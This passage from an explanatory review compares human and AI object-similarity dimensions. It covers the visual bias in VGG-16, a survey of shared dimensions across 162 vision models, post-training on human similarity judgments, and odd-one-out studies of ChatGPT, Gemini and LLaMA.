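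The scores also show when people and the network make the same choice for different reasons, which Mahner and colleagues found in a sizeable fraction of triplets. Suppose that a network has no animal dimension but has one for brown, with loadings of 1.5 for the lion, 1.3 for the beetle and 0 for the coin. The lion and the beetle then have a similarity of 1.95, almost the same as before, and the coin is again the odd one out. If a brown wooden bowl with a loading of 1.4 replaces the coin, the lion and the bowl become the most similar pair, at 2.10. The network then picks the beetle as the odd one out, while most people would surely pick the bowl.

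Humans and the network may therefore agree on one set of triplets but disagree on another in which colour and kind lead to different answers. The evidence better supports a difference in emphasis, together with network dimensions that only approximate their human counterparts, than a complete difference. The institute's article makes the stronger suggestion that AI systems might "think and make decisions in entirely different ways". The study's numbers don't support "entirely", because some pairs of dimensions correlate at 0.80 and the agreement between the two similarity matrices depends on dozens of dimensions.

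### Could the method have produced the bias?

All three raters came from the researchers' laboratory, so they may have known what result to expect and probably shared ideas about what counts as semantic. They did not know whether a dimension came from people or the network, so their expectations could not easily have favoured either. But the blinding may have been imperfect, because the network's data contain 13 photographs of each object and the human data only one. A rater who saw several photographs of the same object among a dimension's top images could have guessed that it came from the network.

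The analysis with text vectors is a better reply because it showed a similar visual bias without using the raters' judgements. Mahner and colleagues recruited online raters from outside the laboratory for their survey of 162 networks, but these raters labelled only network dimensions, so their labels could not confirm the contrast with human dimensions. The simplest remedy would be for outside raters to judge the human and VGG-16 dimensions together.

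The additional photographs could also have made the network's dimensions more visual, since photographs of the same object differ only in appearance. This effect should be small, because only about one random triplet in 670 contains two photographs of the same object. In nearly all triplets, the network chooses among three different objects, as people do.

Noise may matter more. Only the human choices are noisy, so a weak property is harder to detect in them than in the network's choices. If weak properties are more often visual than semantic, the fit would miss more visual dimensions in people than in the network and exaggerate the difference in how many each has. Noise would affect the relevance scores less, because a dimension too weak to detect would rarely decide a choice. Researchers could measure the effect by adding human-like noise to the network's choices and fitting VICE again.

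Another objection is that telling participants to focus on the object could have steered them towards its meaning and away from the colours and textures of the whole picture. The control experiment with 300 triplets makes this unlikely, since people who considered the entire image made nearly the same choices. But neither group had to judge by appearance. People can ignore meaning when a task requires it, and their dimensions would then presumably be more visual. The semantic emphasis describes how people judge similarity when nobody tells them which properties to use. Mahner and colleagues also call for more work on how instructions affect comparisons between people and networks.

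The network never performed this kind of task. The researchers calculated its choices from activations it had learned for a different purpose. DimPred's success suggests that networks do contain the semantic information. The visual bias therefore means that this information has less weight in the similarities when all the activations are used without reweighting.

How much weight the comparison deserves depends on the layer and the similarity measure. The choice of layer cannot have created VGG-16's visual bias, since the earlier layers were even more visual. The dot product is harder to defend, because a distance-based measure can group the same photographs differently, as it did with the strawberry, the cherry and the fire engine. Testing other layers does not address this problem. With a distance-based measure, the survey of 162 networks again found both visual and semantic dimensions,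 but it cannot show whether the gap between networks and humans would be smaller without human dimensions rated in the same way. Refitting VGG-16's dimensions with that measure and having the same raters judge them would answer that directly.

Human similarity judgements may not be the right comparison for a network that recognises objects. People have time to think about what a koala is before they decide whether it belongs with a doormat, but the fast process by which the visual system recognises the koala may depend on mostly visual properties, much as VGG-16 does. Mahner and colleagues accept this possibility and consider it an open question whether parts of the visual cortex have a similar visual bias. Even if some parts do, VGG-16 would still be an incomplete model of the judgements people make when they compare objects.

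## Which dimensions 162 vision models share

The comparison with people covered VGG-16 and four other networks, too few to show which dimensions vision models generally share. In 2026, Mahner and colleagues surveyed 162 models. They ran the same 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 of each object, through every model and used symmetric factorisation to split the similarities in each model's next-to-last layer into 50 dimensions. All 8,100 dimensions had loadings on the same photographs, so the researchers could compare any dimension of one model with any dimension of another.

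The set consists of 99 convolutional networks like VGG-16, 51 transformers, and 12 models of other designs. Transformers divide an image into patches and combine information across them. Many of the models learned to sort photographs into labelled classes. Others learned from captions or unlabelled images, and 25 each learned one specialised task, such as estimating depth or removing noise.

### Scoring how widely a dimension recurs

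The universality score measures how consistently a dimension reappears in the other 161 models. It starts from the agreement between two dimensions, which is the squared cosine of their loadings *w* and *v*:

$$s = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i v_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2\;\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Here *i* runs over the photographs. The result is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a loading on both dimensions. Here are invented loadings for two models, A and B, with two dimensions each:

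| Photograph | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A1 and B1 are both about animals, and their agreement is (1 × 2 + 1 × 1)² / (2 × 5) = 0.9. The agreement is 0.1 for A1 and B2, 0 for A2 and B1, and 0.4 for A2 and B2.

The next step pairs the dimensions one to one, with the method SRF uses to match repeated runs. It pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 1.3 instead of 0.1. Mahner and colleagues also tried pairing each dimension with its best match, even if several dimensions shared that match. In that version, 43 per cent of dimensions were never the best match for anything, but the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 with the originals.

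Because loadings are never negative, even unrelated dimensions agree to some extent, especially if they cover many photographs. Two dimensions that each have a loading of 1 on a random half of the photographs have an expected agreement of about 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for a random tenth. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the photographs in the other model 1,000 times and repeated the matching each time. They set a threshold *a* at the agreement that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded, and replaced *s* with (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or with 0 if *s* was below the threshold. If the threshold in the example were 0.2, the match for A1 would score 0.875 and the match for A2 0.25.

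A dimension's universality is the average of these corrected scores over all the other models. A value of 0.44 could therefore mean that half the other models have a close counterpart and the rest have none, or that all of them have a rough one. The score also drops when models divide the same property differently. Suppose one model has one column for 20 animals, and another has separate columns for the 10 mammals and the 10 birds among them. The animal column can match only one of the two, with an agreement of 0.5, although both models separate animals from everything else.

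### How far the models agree

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. As a baseline, the researchers factorised each model five times from different random starts and scored the runs against each other. The median was 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64 per cent of the agreement typical of one model with itself. This comparison probably overstates the differences between models a little, because retraining the same network would also change its dimensions, and the repeated factorisations don't measure that change. Still, the models converge only in part. Most have both widely shared and idiosyncratic dimensions, with 80 per cent having at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and one in the bottom quarter.

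Averaging a model's 50 scores gives a universality score for the whole model. The ranking of models by this average changed little when the researchers used only a fifth of the models for the comparison (a correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking). It changed somewhat more when they switched to ObjectNet (a correlation of 0.81), which contains photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles.

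The average trained model scored 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise, 0.031 for dimensions calculated directly from the photographs' pixels, and 0.047 for untrained networks with random weights. The shared dimensions therefore do not come simply from the strongest patterns in the pixels. But untrained networks compared only with each other averaged 0.223, slightly higher than the trained models. Agreement between networks is therefore not in itself a sign of learning, although training does change which dimensions they share.

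### What the shared dimensions are about

Having people judge all 8,100 dimensions would have been impractical, so the researchers grouped similar ones and chose 1,059 representatives. Online participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on a dimension, at most one per object. They decided whether the photographs shared a kind of object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. After an attention check, 432 of the 570 participants remained.

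Of the least universal dimensions, 78 per cent had no common property that most raters could see, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Semantic and mixed dimensions together made up 80 per cent of the most universal group. One semantic dimension, which groups photographs of prepared food, had a universality of 0.30, and a mixed one, which groups green outdoor plants, had 0.29. A dimension that raters called visual, which groups round objects such as dials and wheels, scored 0.15, and one that all ten of its raters found meaningless scored 0.01.

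The labels are only moderately reliable. On average, a rater agreed with the majority label 65 per cent of the time, and raters disagreed most about mixed dimensions. Two checks that use no ratings support the overall pattern. The researchers predicted each dimension's loadings from the meanings of the objects' names, using word vectors or WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Dimensions that were easier to predict this way tended to be more universal, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68. The accuracy of predictions from simple image statistics, such as brightness and colour, was unrelated to universality.

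The second check uses the 12 photographs of each object, which should have similar loadings on a semantic dimension but may differ on a visual one. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, differences between objects accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance in loadings. In the least universal tenth, differences between photographs of the same object accounted for about 71 per cent.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that universal dimensions are conceptual and that model-specific ones depend more on low-level visual properties. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Raters called about the same share of dimensions visual at every level of universality, and the image statistics predicted model-specific dimensions no better than universal ones. The 71 per cent of variance within objects is not good evidence of visual content either, because random loadings would put about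 92 per cent there. Most model-specific dimensions are better described as uninterpretable. Some may still reflect subtle textures that people overlook, since raters who disagreed with a "visual" label most often chose "neither".

The researchers repeated the survey at three earlier depths, with new ratings, and found that models agreed more in early layers (an average of 0.377) than in the next-to-last one. These averages are not strictly comparable, because each depth has its own set of dimensions to match. Raters called only 3 per cent of the early dimensions semantic and 14 per cent mixed, so what models share there is mostly not conceptual. At every depth, the more universal dimensions tended to be more semantic, and this tendency grew stronger towards the output.

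### Architecture, training and size

The researchers then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. The effect is either the share of the variation in universality that goes with the difference, or the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

| Models differ in | Number of models | Estimated effect | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | 7% of variation | 0.33 |
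| Method of learning without labels | 10 | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 | 38% of variation | 0.43 |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | −0.18 standard deviations | Above 0.99 |
| Visual task | 23 | 60% of variation | Below 0.001 |

Only the visual task had a statistically significant effect, but several groups are too small to rule out effects of the other factors. The clearest case is the ten models that learned without labels, where contrastive methods, which learn by comparing images, gave more universal dimensions than methods such as guessing how far a photograph has been rotated. The gap was very large, at 1.76 standard deviations, and missed significance only after a correction for the number of comparisons. The estimate for captions is also large but comes from only nine models. Among those nine, the models that learned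 from captions alone scored lowest, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that language makes dimensions more universal.

Even the near-zero estimate for the two versions of ImageNet is uncertain, because with six models per group, a difference of about one standard deviation in either direction is still possible. The architecture comparison is more informative because it makes a dominant effect unlikely, although its 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 29 per cent of the variation.

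The evidence on size and accuracy is stronger. Larger or more accurate networks do not generally have more widely shared dimensions. Universality had a correlation of 0.08 with the number of parameters across all 162 models, and a rank correlation of −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy across 101 models. With this many models, true correlations much above 0.2 are unlikely.

The significant effect comes from Taskonomy, a benchmark whose networks have the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks about three-dimensional structure, other geometric tasks, and two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise. All the groups scored low, averaging between 0.05 and 0.12. The training task can therefore affect universality, even if it does not explain why universality varies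 across the full set.

Seven CLIP models trained on different collections of web photographs had more similar universality scores than seven models drawn at random from the survey. But the random models also differed in architecture and task, so this shows only that the choice of collection matters less than all the differences combined. Among four other models, the one trained on faces scored 0.056, the one trained on scenes scored 0.086, and the two trained on separate, varied collections of objects scored just over 0.10. Varied training photographs may raise the score, but only one model was trained on each collection, and the collections also differed in size.

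### Human choices and macaque recordings

To test whether the shared dimensions matter for human similarity, Mahner and colleagues used each model's dimensions to predict about 4.6 million odd-one-out choices, without fitting anything to the choices. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the choices more accurately, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. When the researchers split each model's dimensions at the median universality, the universal half predicted 42 per cent of choices correctly and the model-specific half 37 per cent. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and the noise ceiling is about 67 per cent, so the universal half covers about a quarter of the distance from guessing to the ceiling and the model-specific half about a tenth.

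The researchers also predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, in two macaques that had seen the same photographs. For each model, they fitted a regression from its 50 dimensions to the responses at each of 298 recording sites and tested it on photographs left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.36 on average for trained models and 0.16 for untrained ones. A model's universality correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of its predictions, and the universal half of the dimensions again predicted responses better than the other half.

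Category membership accounts for part of the link between universal dimensions and human choices, but apparently not for the link with macaque neural activity. When the researchers adjusted for how consistently each model's dimensions grouped photographs of the same object, the correlation with human choices fell from 0.76 to 0.58, while the correlation with macaque activity remained at about 0.76.

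The correlations across models warrant some caution because many of the 162 are closely related. The Taskonomy networks, for example, all have low universality, and if they also predict choices poorly, they could account for much of the 0.76. Comparing the two halves avoids this problem because it is done within each model. The dimensions that untrained networks shared with each other also went with better predictions of human choices (a correlation of 0.67), but not of macaque activity (0.06). Some of the link with behaviour may therefore come from the photographs and the networks' design rather than from what networks learn.

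### Shared dimensions and the visual bias

The survey only appears to contradict the earlier finding by Mahner and colleagues that visual and mixed dimensions dominate in VGG-16 and, to a lesser extent, in CLIP. The survey describes the dimensions that many models share, whereas the earlier study described all the dimensions found in one model. Raters called only 19 per cent of the survey's representative dimensions purely semantic.

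A widely shared dimension also doesn't necessarily have much influence on a model's similarities. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less of the model's similarity matrix the remaining dimensions explained. This loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a median correlation of 0.08 within models, so dimensions that hardly any other model has contribute about as much as widely shared ones.

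The earlier example of a lion, a beetle and a coin shows how two systems can share a dimension and still choose differently. The lion and the beetle had animal loadings of 1.6 and 1.2, which gave them a similarity of 1.92 and made the coin the odd one out. Suppose a network has the same animal dimension with every loading halved. The squared cosine between the two versions is 1, because it ignores scale. But the similarity of the lion and the beetle falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The beetle and the coin, which have a similarity of 0.75 from their shared roundness and shine, are now the most similar pair, so the network picks the lion as the odd one out.

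This would explain how networks can contain human-like semantic dimensions and still have a visual bias, but the survey does not prove it. Nobody matched the universal dimensions one by one with human dimensions or compared their weights, and the two studies measured similarity differently. The model-specific dimensions also helped to predict human choices. The models predicted 44 per cent of them on average with all 50 dimensions, slightly more than with the universal half alone. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving each of a network's dimensions one adjustable weight, fitting the weights to human choices, and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

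### Post-training on human similarity judgments

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) tests a more flexible adjustment. The researchers left SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, unchanged and fitted a linear transformation of its activations to the THINGS choices. The transformation can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix them. SigLIP's agreement with people's odd-one-out choices rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, against a ceiling of 66.7 per cent. As with DimPred, the activations must already have contained most of the information needed. But because the transformation can also mix directions, the result does not show that reweighting existing dimensions would be enough.

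The adjusted model then served as a teacher for other models. According to Lampinen and Greff (2025) in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, the THINGS task uses so few photographs that large models trained directly on the human choices quickly memorise them and lose skills they had before. The researchers therefore used the teacher, which can judge any photograph. They sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's activations and made 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and a third from another. For every triplet, the teacher supplied the probability *p* of keeping each pair together.

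The last step adjusts the weights of a student model so that its own probabilities *q* come close to the teacher's. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* is from *p*:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and the student gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The divergence is 0.32, and it would fall to 0 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A further penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values, to preserve what it has learned.

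The largest improvements were in comparisons between very different kinds of things. In a new set of judgments from 473 people, the original models matched 36 to 57 per cent of choices about such triplets, and the post-trained models matched 66 to 69 per cent. Two individual participants would agree with each other less often than that, because the researchers scored the models against the majority answer. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people exclude the starfish, but most of the vision models exclude the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture. One original model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After post-training, it placed them close to other animals.

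Post-training also made the models more similar to each other. In the 2026 survey, Mahner and colleagues found that the universality score rose in eight of the nine models they tested, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. The models' dimensions also predicted 58 per cent of human choices, up from 48. The correlation between predicted and recorded macaque activity rose from 0.35 to 0.40, although the training used no brain data.

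Because the researchers changed the models, this is better evidence that human-like similarities and universal dimensions go together than a correlation across existing models. But all the students learned from the same teacher, and they may have become more universal partly by acquiring features of SigLIP, which was trained in much the same way as the CLIP models in the survey. Training the same students with an unadjusted SigLIP as the teacher would separate this effect from the effect of human-like similarities. Raters would also have to label the dimensions before and after post-training to show whether the visual bias itself shrank.

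### Training goals that favour meaning

A simpler change in training may have a similar effect without human similarity judgments. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. To define the classes, they found the directions along which an existing network's activations for the photographs varied most, then split the photographs at the median of each direction. Three directions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, each with well over 100,000 photographs.

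Networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched human similarities better than the same architecture trained on 1,000 classes. They also outperformed every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. The advantage held for 82 per cent of the THINGS objects and was largest for living things. Even with about 1 per cent of the photographs, networks trained on broad classes did better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

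A likely reason is that training with broad classes rewards a network for treating a spaniel and a terrier alike, while ordinary classification does not. But the classes have to be meaningful. Classes based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, did not produce the same benefit for brain data. Eight classes defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) produced a better match with human similarities than the usual 1,000, though not quite as good as the CLIP classes. So the benefit does not depend entirely on knowledge from CLIP.

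Mehta and Bonner compared whole similarity matrices without extracting dimensions. Their networks clearly separate broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and these distinctions matter most in random triplets. It is still unknown whether the networks also have more semantic dimensions or only a few very strong ones.

Other training goals have different effects. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reviews evidence that self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, organises images by semantic category. Training a network to fill in hidden parts of an image puts more emphasis on local features and texture. Neither goal uses labels or captions, so a network can group images by meaning without language.

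Training on captions can still change how a network organises features semantically. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) found such differences between training on captions and training on class labels, but no gain in accuracy from captions. This fits the survey's result that accuracy is a poor predictor of how universal a model's dimensions are.

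Many methods that train networks without labels add a few layers, called a projection head, that researchers usually discard after training. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) reports that these layers match human similarity judgments on THINGS better than the rest of the network does. Layers that represent which objects tend to appear together in photographs also tend to match people better, so people and networks may both group a fork with a plate because the two often appear together. Analyzing only the main network could therefore miss some of the semantic structure that training produces.

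## Dimensions in the choices of language and multimodal models

Researchers could read the activations of all 162 vision models in the survey. But many large language models return only text to outside users, who therefore cannot calculate similarities from the models' activations. These models can still answer odd-one-out questions, and SPoSE needs only the answers. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the 66 human dimensions with dimensions derived from 4.7 million choices by each of two models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in June 2025.

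ChatGPT-3.5 takes only text, while the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 also takes images. Newer models have since replaced both, so their gaps matter less than the study's method and its claim that human-like concepts "emerge naturally".

### How the two models made their choices

Both models received the same triplets as people. For ChatGPT, the researchers replaced each photograph with the object's name and a short definition. In the THINGS definition of a lion, for example, "large predatory feline" comes before any mention of its tawny coat. The researchers asked ChatGPT which object was the odd one out and told it to answer before explaining. Gemini received the three photographs side by side, with nearly the same instructions as the human participants, including the advice to focus on the object. It declined some trials because it classed a picture as sensitive, and the researchers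 replaced those images.

The researchers fitted SPoSE to each set of choices, starting from 100 columns. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, and they kept the 66 with the largest total loadings to match the number in the human set. Each row of the table shows how well a system's dimensions predict that system's own choices, so the accuracies do not measure agreement with people.

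| Source of the choices | Accuracy on new choices | Noise ceiling | Share of the distance from guessing to the ceiling | Correlation for 48 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% | 0.71 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% | 0.85 |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% | 0.90 |

The dimensions therefore capture about three quarters of what is predictable in the models' choices, compared with nine tenths for people. Du and colleagues report higher figures for the models, 87 and 86 per cent, because they divide accuracy by the ceiling without first subtracting the one-third accuracy expected from guessing.

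The low ceilings for the models are puzzling. To estimate them, the researchers repeated 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each, with the randomness setting close to zero. A model should then give almost the same answer every time, which would put the ceiling near 100 per cent. Something other than randomness, perhaps the order of the objects, must have changed many of the answers.

Most dimensions recurred when the researchers repeated the fit from 20 random starts. For 37 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, the average correlation with the closest match in the other runs was above 0.90. Gemini's were less stable, with 31 above 0.80 and one at 0.22. The dimensions also contain much category information. When the researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average, they were right for 83 per cent of objects with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78 per cent with Gemini's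 and 87 per cent with people's.

### Labelling and matching the dimensions

Ten of the researchers named the models' dimensions from the 12 images with the highest loadings, and the lead authors chose the final labels. They used images for ChatGPT's dimensions too, although ChatGPT had received only words. They judged 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's easy to interpret, compared with 62 for people. As a control, they assigned random numbers to the objects, calculated choices from those numbers and fitted SPoSE to the choices. The resulting dimensions had no recognisable theme, so SPoSE does not produce meaningful dimensions from any data it is given.

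A later Gemini model also labelled the dimensions. The researchers marked its label as inconsistent with theirs for 12 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 24 of Gemini's. Many of the disagreements concerned appearance. For example, the researchers called one of Gemini's dimensions "round", while the later model called it "obsolete technology". The researchers attribute the disagreements to the model's difficulty with abstraction, but some of their own labels may also be wrong, since nobody checked them against objects further down the rankings.

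Many of the models' dimensions resemble human ones, such as those for animals, food, electronics, vehicles and weapons. Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. At a threshold of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions.

These thresholds are low compared with the 0.8 that studies of repeated fits required. Suppose 200 of the 1,854 objects are animals and 40 of those are birds. If each dimension has a loading of 1 for every member of its group and 0 for all other objects, the bird and animal dimensions correlate at 0.43. They would count as a match even though four fifths of the animals have a loading of 0 on the bird dimension.

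This problem occurs in practice, because the models often divided categories more finely than people did. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals, livestock, birds, insects and sea creatures, and others for vegetables, fruit, nuts, cereals and condiments. Sometimes the models instead merged human dimensions. Gemini's insect dimension, for instance, combined parts of the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things.

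### Missing colours and other gaps

The clearest gap between the human and model dimensions is in colour. Seven of the human dimensions are named only after colours, while ChatGPT has none like this and Gemini has only "colourful" and a dimension for green plants. ChatGPT does have some dimensions for shape and texture, such as "grainy", "thin or flat" and "spiky". Gemini has more, including "round", "fine-grained pattern" and several for crowded or stacked things.

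Du and colleagues classed a larger share of dimensions as semantic in both models than in people. This is the opposite of the visual bias that Mahner and colleagues found in vision networks. Du and colleagues also analysed SimCLR, a vision network that learned from images without labels, and nearly all of its 32 dimensions were visual. So artificial networks do not generally rely more on appearance than people do. The balance between visual and semantic dimensions depends on what a network learned from and on how researchers obtain its similarities.

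ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions may reflect its input rather than a difference from people. People's choices also gave no dimensions for colour or texture when Stoinski and colleagues asked them to judge object names. These choices are a fairer comparison for ChatGPT, which was given names and definitions, than choices about photographs. When Du and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.1 detailed captions of the photographs instead of definitions, dimensions for colour and spatial arrangement appeared, but the match with human similarities rose only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.53.

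Gemini's gap is harder to explain this way, because it received the photographs. Either it represented colour poorly or colour had little influence on its choices. One example in the study suggests that colour can have little influence on a model's choices even when the model can use it. In a triplet where people grouped two objects because both were red, ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective. When the researchers told it to concentrate on colour, it made the same choice as people.

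The models also used fewer properties for each object than people did. Keeping only the 3 to 8 largest loadings per object for ChatGPT, or 2 to 10 for Gemini, preserved 95 to 99 per cent of predictive performance. The same result for people required 7 to 13 loadings. The models may rely more on an object's category, while people also consider secondary properties such as being shiny or round.

### Comparison with brain activity

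Du and colleagues then tested whether the dimensions correspond to brain activity. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They analysed the scans of the four people who finished all the sessions and tested the dimensions on scenes that everyone had seen.

Neither people nor the models had judged these scenes, so the researchers predicted the loadings from CLIP's image and text features, much as DimPred does. They then used the predicted loadings to calculate the similarities between scenes, and correlated these with the similarities between the scanned activity patterns in small spheres throughout the brain. They also used the loadings to predict the activity at each measurement point in the scans.

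| Dimensions | Matching similarities | Predicting activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | About 85% of the human result | Almost equal to the human result |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | About 60% of the human result | About 90% of the human result |

The match was best in regions that respond strongly to bodies, faces or places. The two columns probably differ so much because the first comparison uses the loadings at their original size, while the second fits a new weight for every dimension at each measurement point. ChatGPT's dimensions therefore contain most of the information that makes the human ones useful for predicting brain activity, but in the wrong proportions.

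However, ChatGPT's 90 per cent could be due more to CLIP than to ChatGPT, because all three sets of loadings for the scenes are combinations of the same CLIP features, which already predict activity in the visual cortex well. CLIP cannot fully explain these results, since the human and Gemini dimensions matched the similarities in these regions better than dimensions fitted to CLIP's own choices did. Researchers could measure CLIP's contribution by repeating the analysis with 66 arbitrary combinations of its features.

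### Do human-like concepts "emerge naturally"?

The claim is correct in that nobody trained either model to imitate human odd-one-out choices. But both models learned from large amounts of human writing, in which people often group tomatoes with other food and lions with other animals. The definitions given to ChatGPT also usually begin with the object's category. Dimensions for food and animals are therefore less surprising in these models than they would be in a system that learned without human language, such as SimCLR, which had few semantic dimensions.

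Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models on 128 THINGS concepts. Each model made 35,000 choices about which of two named objects was more similar to a third. For each model, the researchers placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space and rotated it to fit the human SPoSE loadings as closely as possible. They scored the model by the share of variance in the human loadings that the rotated space explained.

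The strongest predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It raised the explained share by about 13 percentage points after adjustment for size, architecture and other factors. In four models with published versions from several stages of training, the average rose from 0.27 before this training to 0.33 after training on example answers, and to 0.37 after training on preferences between answers, although one model's score fell at the first step. The comparison is correlational, and if a model follows instructions poorly, its answers may not show what it has learned. Whether instruction tuning adds human-like structure or only makes it visible, the structure in ChatGPT's choices probably comes partly from people deliberately shaping its answers.

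The prompt also affects the models' choices. Du and colleagues consider the effect of its wording on their conclusions negligible, but in their example, adding a phrase about colour changed the choice. E and colleagues found larger differences in their October 2026 study of three sizes of the multimodal model Qwen3-VL. The models matched between 37 and 41 per cent of human choices when they had to answer immediately, and between 52 and 55 per cent when they reasoned step by step first. Gemini and ChatGPT had to give their answers before their reasons, so another prompt might have led to different choices and perhaps different dimensions. The phrase "odd one out" may also lead models to treat the task as a puzzle, in which the expected answer is usually the object from another category.

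Keeping 66 dimensions simplifies the comparison but doesn't show how many each model needs. Predictions levelled off at about 60 dimensions, so the cut-off probably removed little. But it can keep narrow dimensions that make the sets look more different, or weak ones that add loose matches. Counts such as "42 out of 66" are therefore less informative than comparing how much each dimension influences choices. Even a dimension that closely matches a human one may influence choices much less, as in the earlier example of a network with halved animal loadings.

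The similarities implied by a model's choices may also differ from those in its internal activations. Du and colleagues compared them in two open models. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.38 for the multimodal model Qwen2-VL, whose choices matched people much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). Qwen2-VL's activations came from the part that processes images, whereas its choices also depended on its language model. This suggests that much of the resemblance to people arises after the visual stage, and that dimensions fitted to a model's choices should not be read as a description of how it represents images.

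In 2023, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh et al.) raised a similar doubt. It reported that people's concepts have much the same structure whichever task researchers use to measure it, while the structure in language models depends more on the task. Among later results, the low correlations between choices and activations fit this finding, but another study found that a larger model's concepts stay stable when the surrounding text changes.

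### Which dimensions text alone recovers

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaMA3-70B before any instruction tuning, when it had only learned to predict the next piece of text. This removes the influence of human feedback, though not of human writing. The researchers gave the model a series of descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description without its word. They used the model's activations at that point as its representation of the concept. With 24 examples, the model produced exactly the right word for 89 per cent of THINGS concepts.

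The examples had little effect on how the concepts were organised. The similarity matrix obtained with one example correlated at 0.80 with the matrix obtained with 120, and the matrix obtained with 24 correlated with it at 0.97. This is a narrower kind of coherence than the 2023 study examined, because only the examples changed, not the task.

Similarities between these representations predicted 52.4 per cent of human odd-one-out choices, a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling. To find out where these predictions failed, Xu and colleagues sorted the triplets by the human dimension that contributed most to the choice. The failure rate was highest for the seven colour dimensions, followed by dimensions for texture, such as coarse patterns, and shape, such as roundness.

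The researchers also tried to use regression to predict each human dimension from the representations. As with DimPred, this tests whether the information is present, even if it has little influence on the model's similarities. Dimensions about kinds of thing and their uses, such as animals, food and transport, were the easiest to predict, and colours were the hardest. Dimensions that were harder to predict tended to have higher failure rates (the correlation between predictability and failure rate was −0.82). So for colour, reweighting what the model has learned from text would not be enough to close the gap with humans.

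Part of this gap arises because the language model does not see the photographs. It can learn from text that strawberries are red, but not whether the umbrella in the THINGS photograph is red or black. Researchers could compare its performance on objects that have a typical colour and objects that come in many colours. If the model did well on the first group, the failure would come mainly from comparing it with people who had seen the photographs, rather than from a lack of information about colour.

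Text does contain a lot of information about other visible and physical properties. Xu and colleagues tested how well the representations could rank objects within a category on one property, such as animals by speed or size, given two examples that marked the extremes of the scale. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property, and the median was 0.82. A property can therefore be recoverable from text when the context specifies it, but still have little effect on general similarity.

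Other evidence supports this. In a separate 2025 study, Qihui Xu and colleagues found that language models without sensory grounding match people less well on features related to the senses and movement than on other features. In brain scans of people viewing THINGS photographs, LLaMA3-70B and the 66 human dimensions explained much of the same activity in higher visual areas, but the human dimensions explained more in early visual areas.

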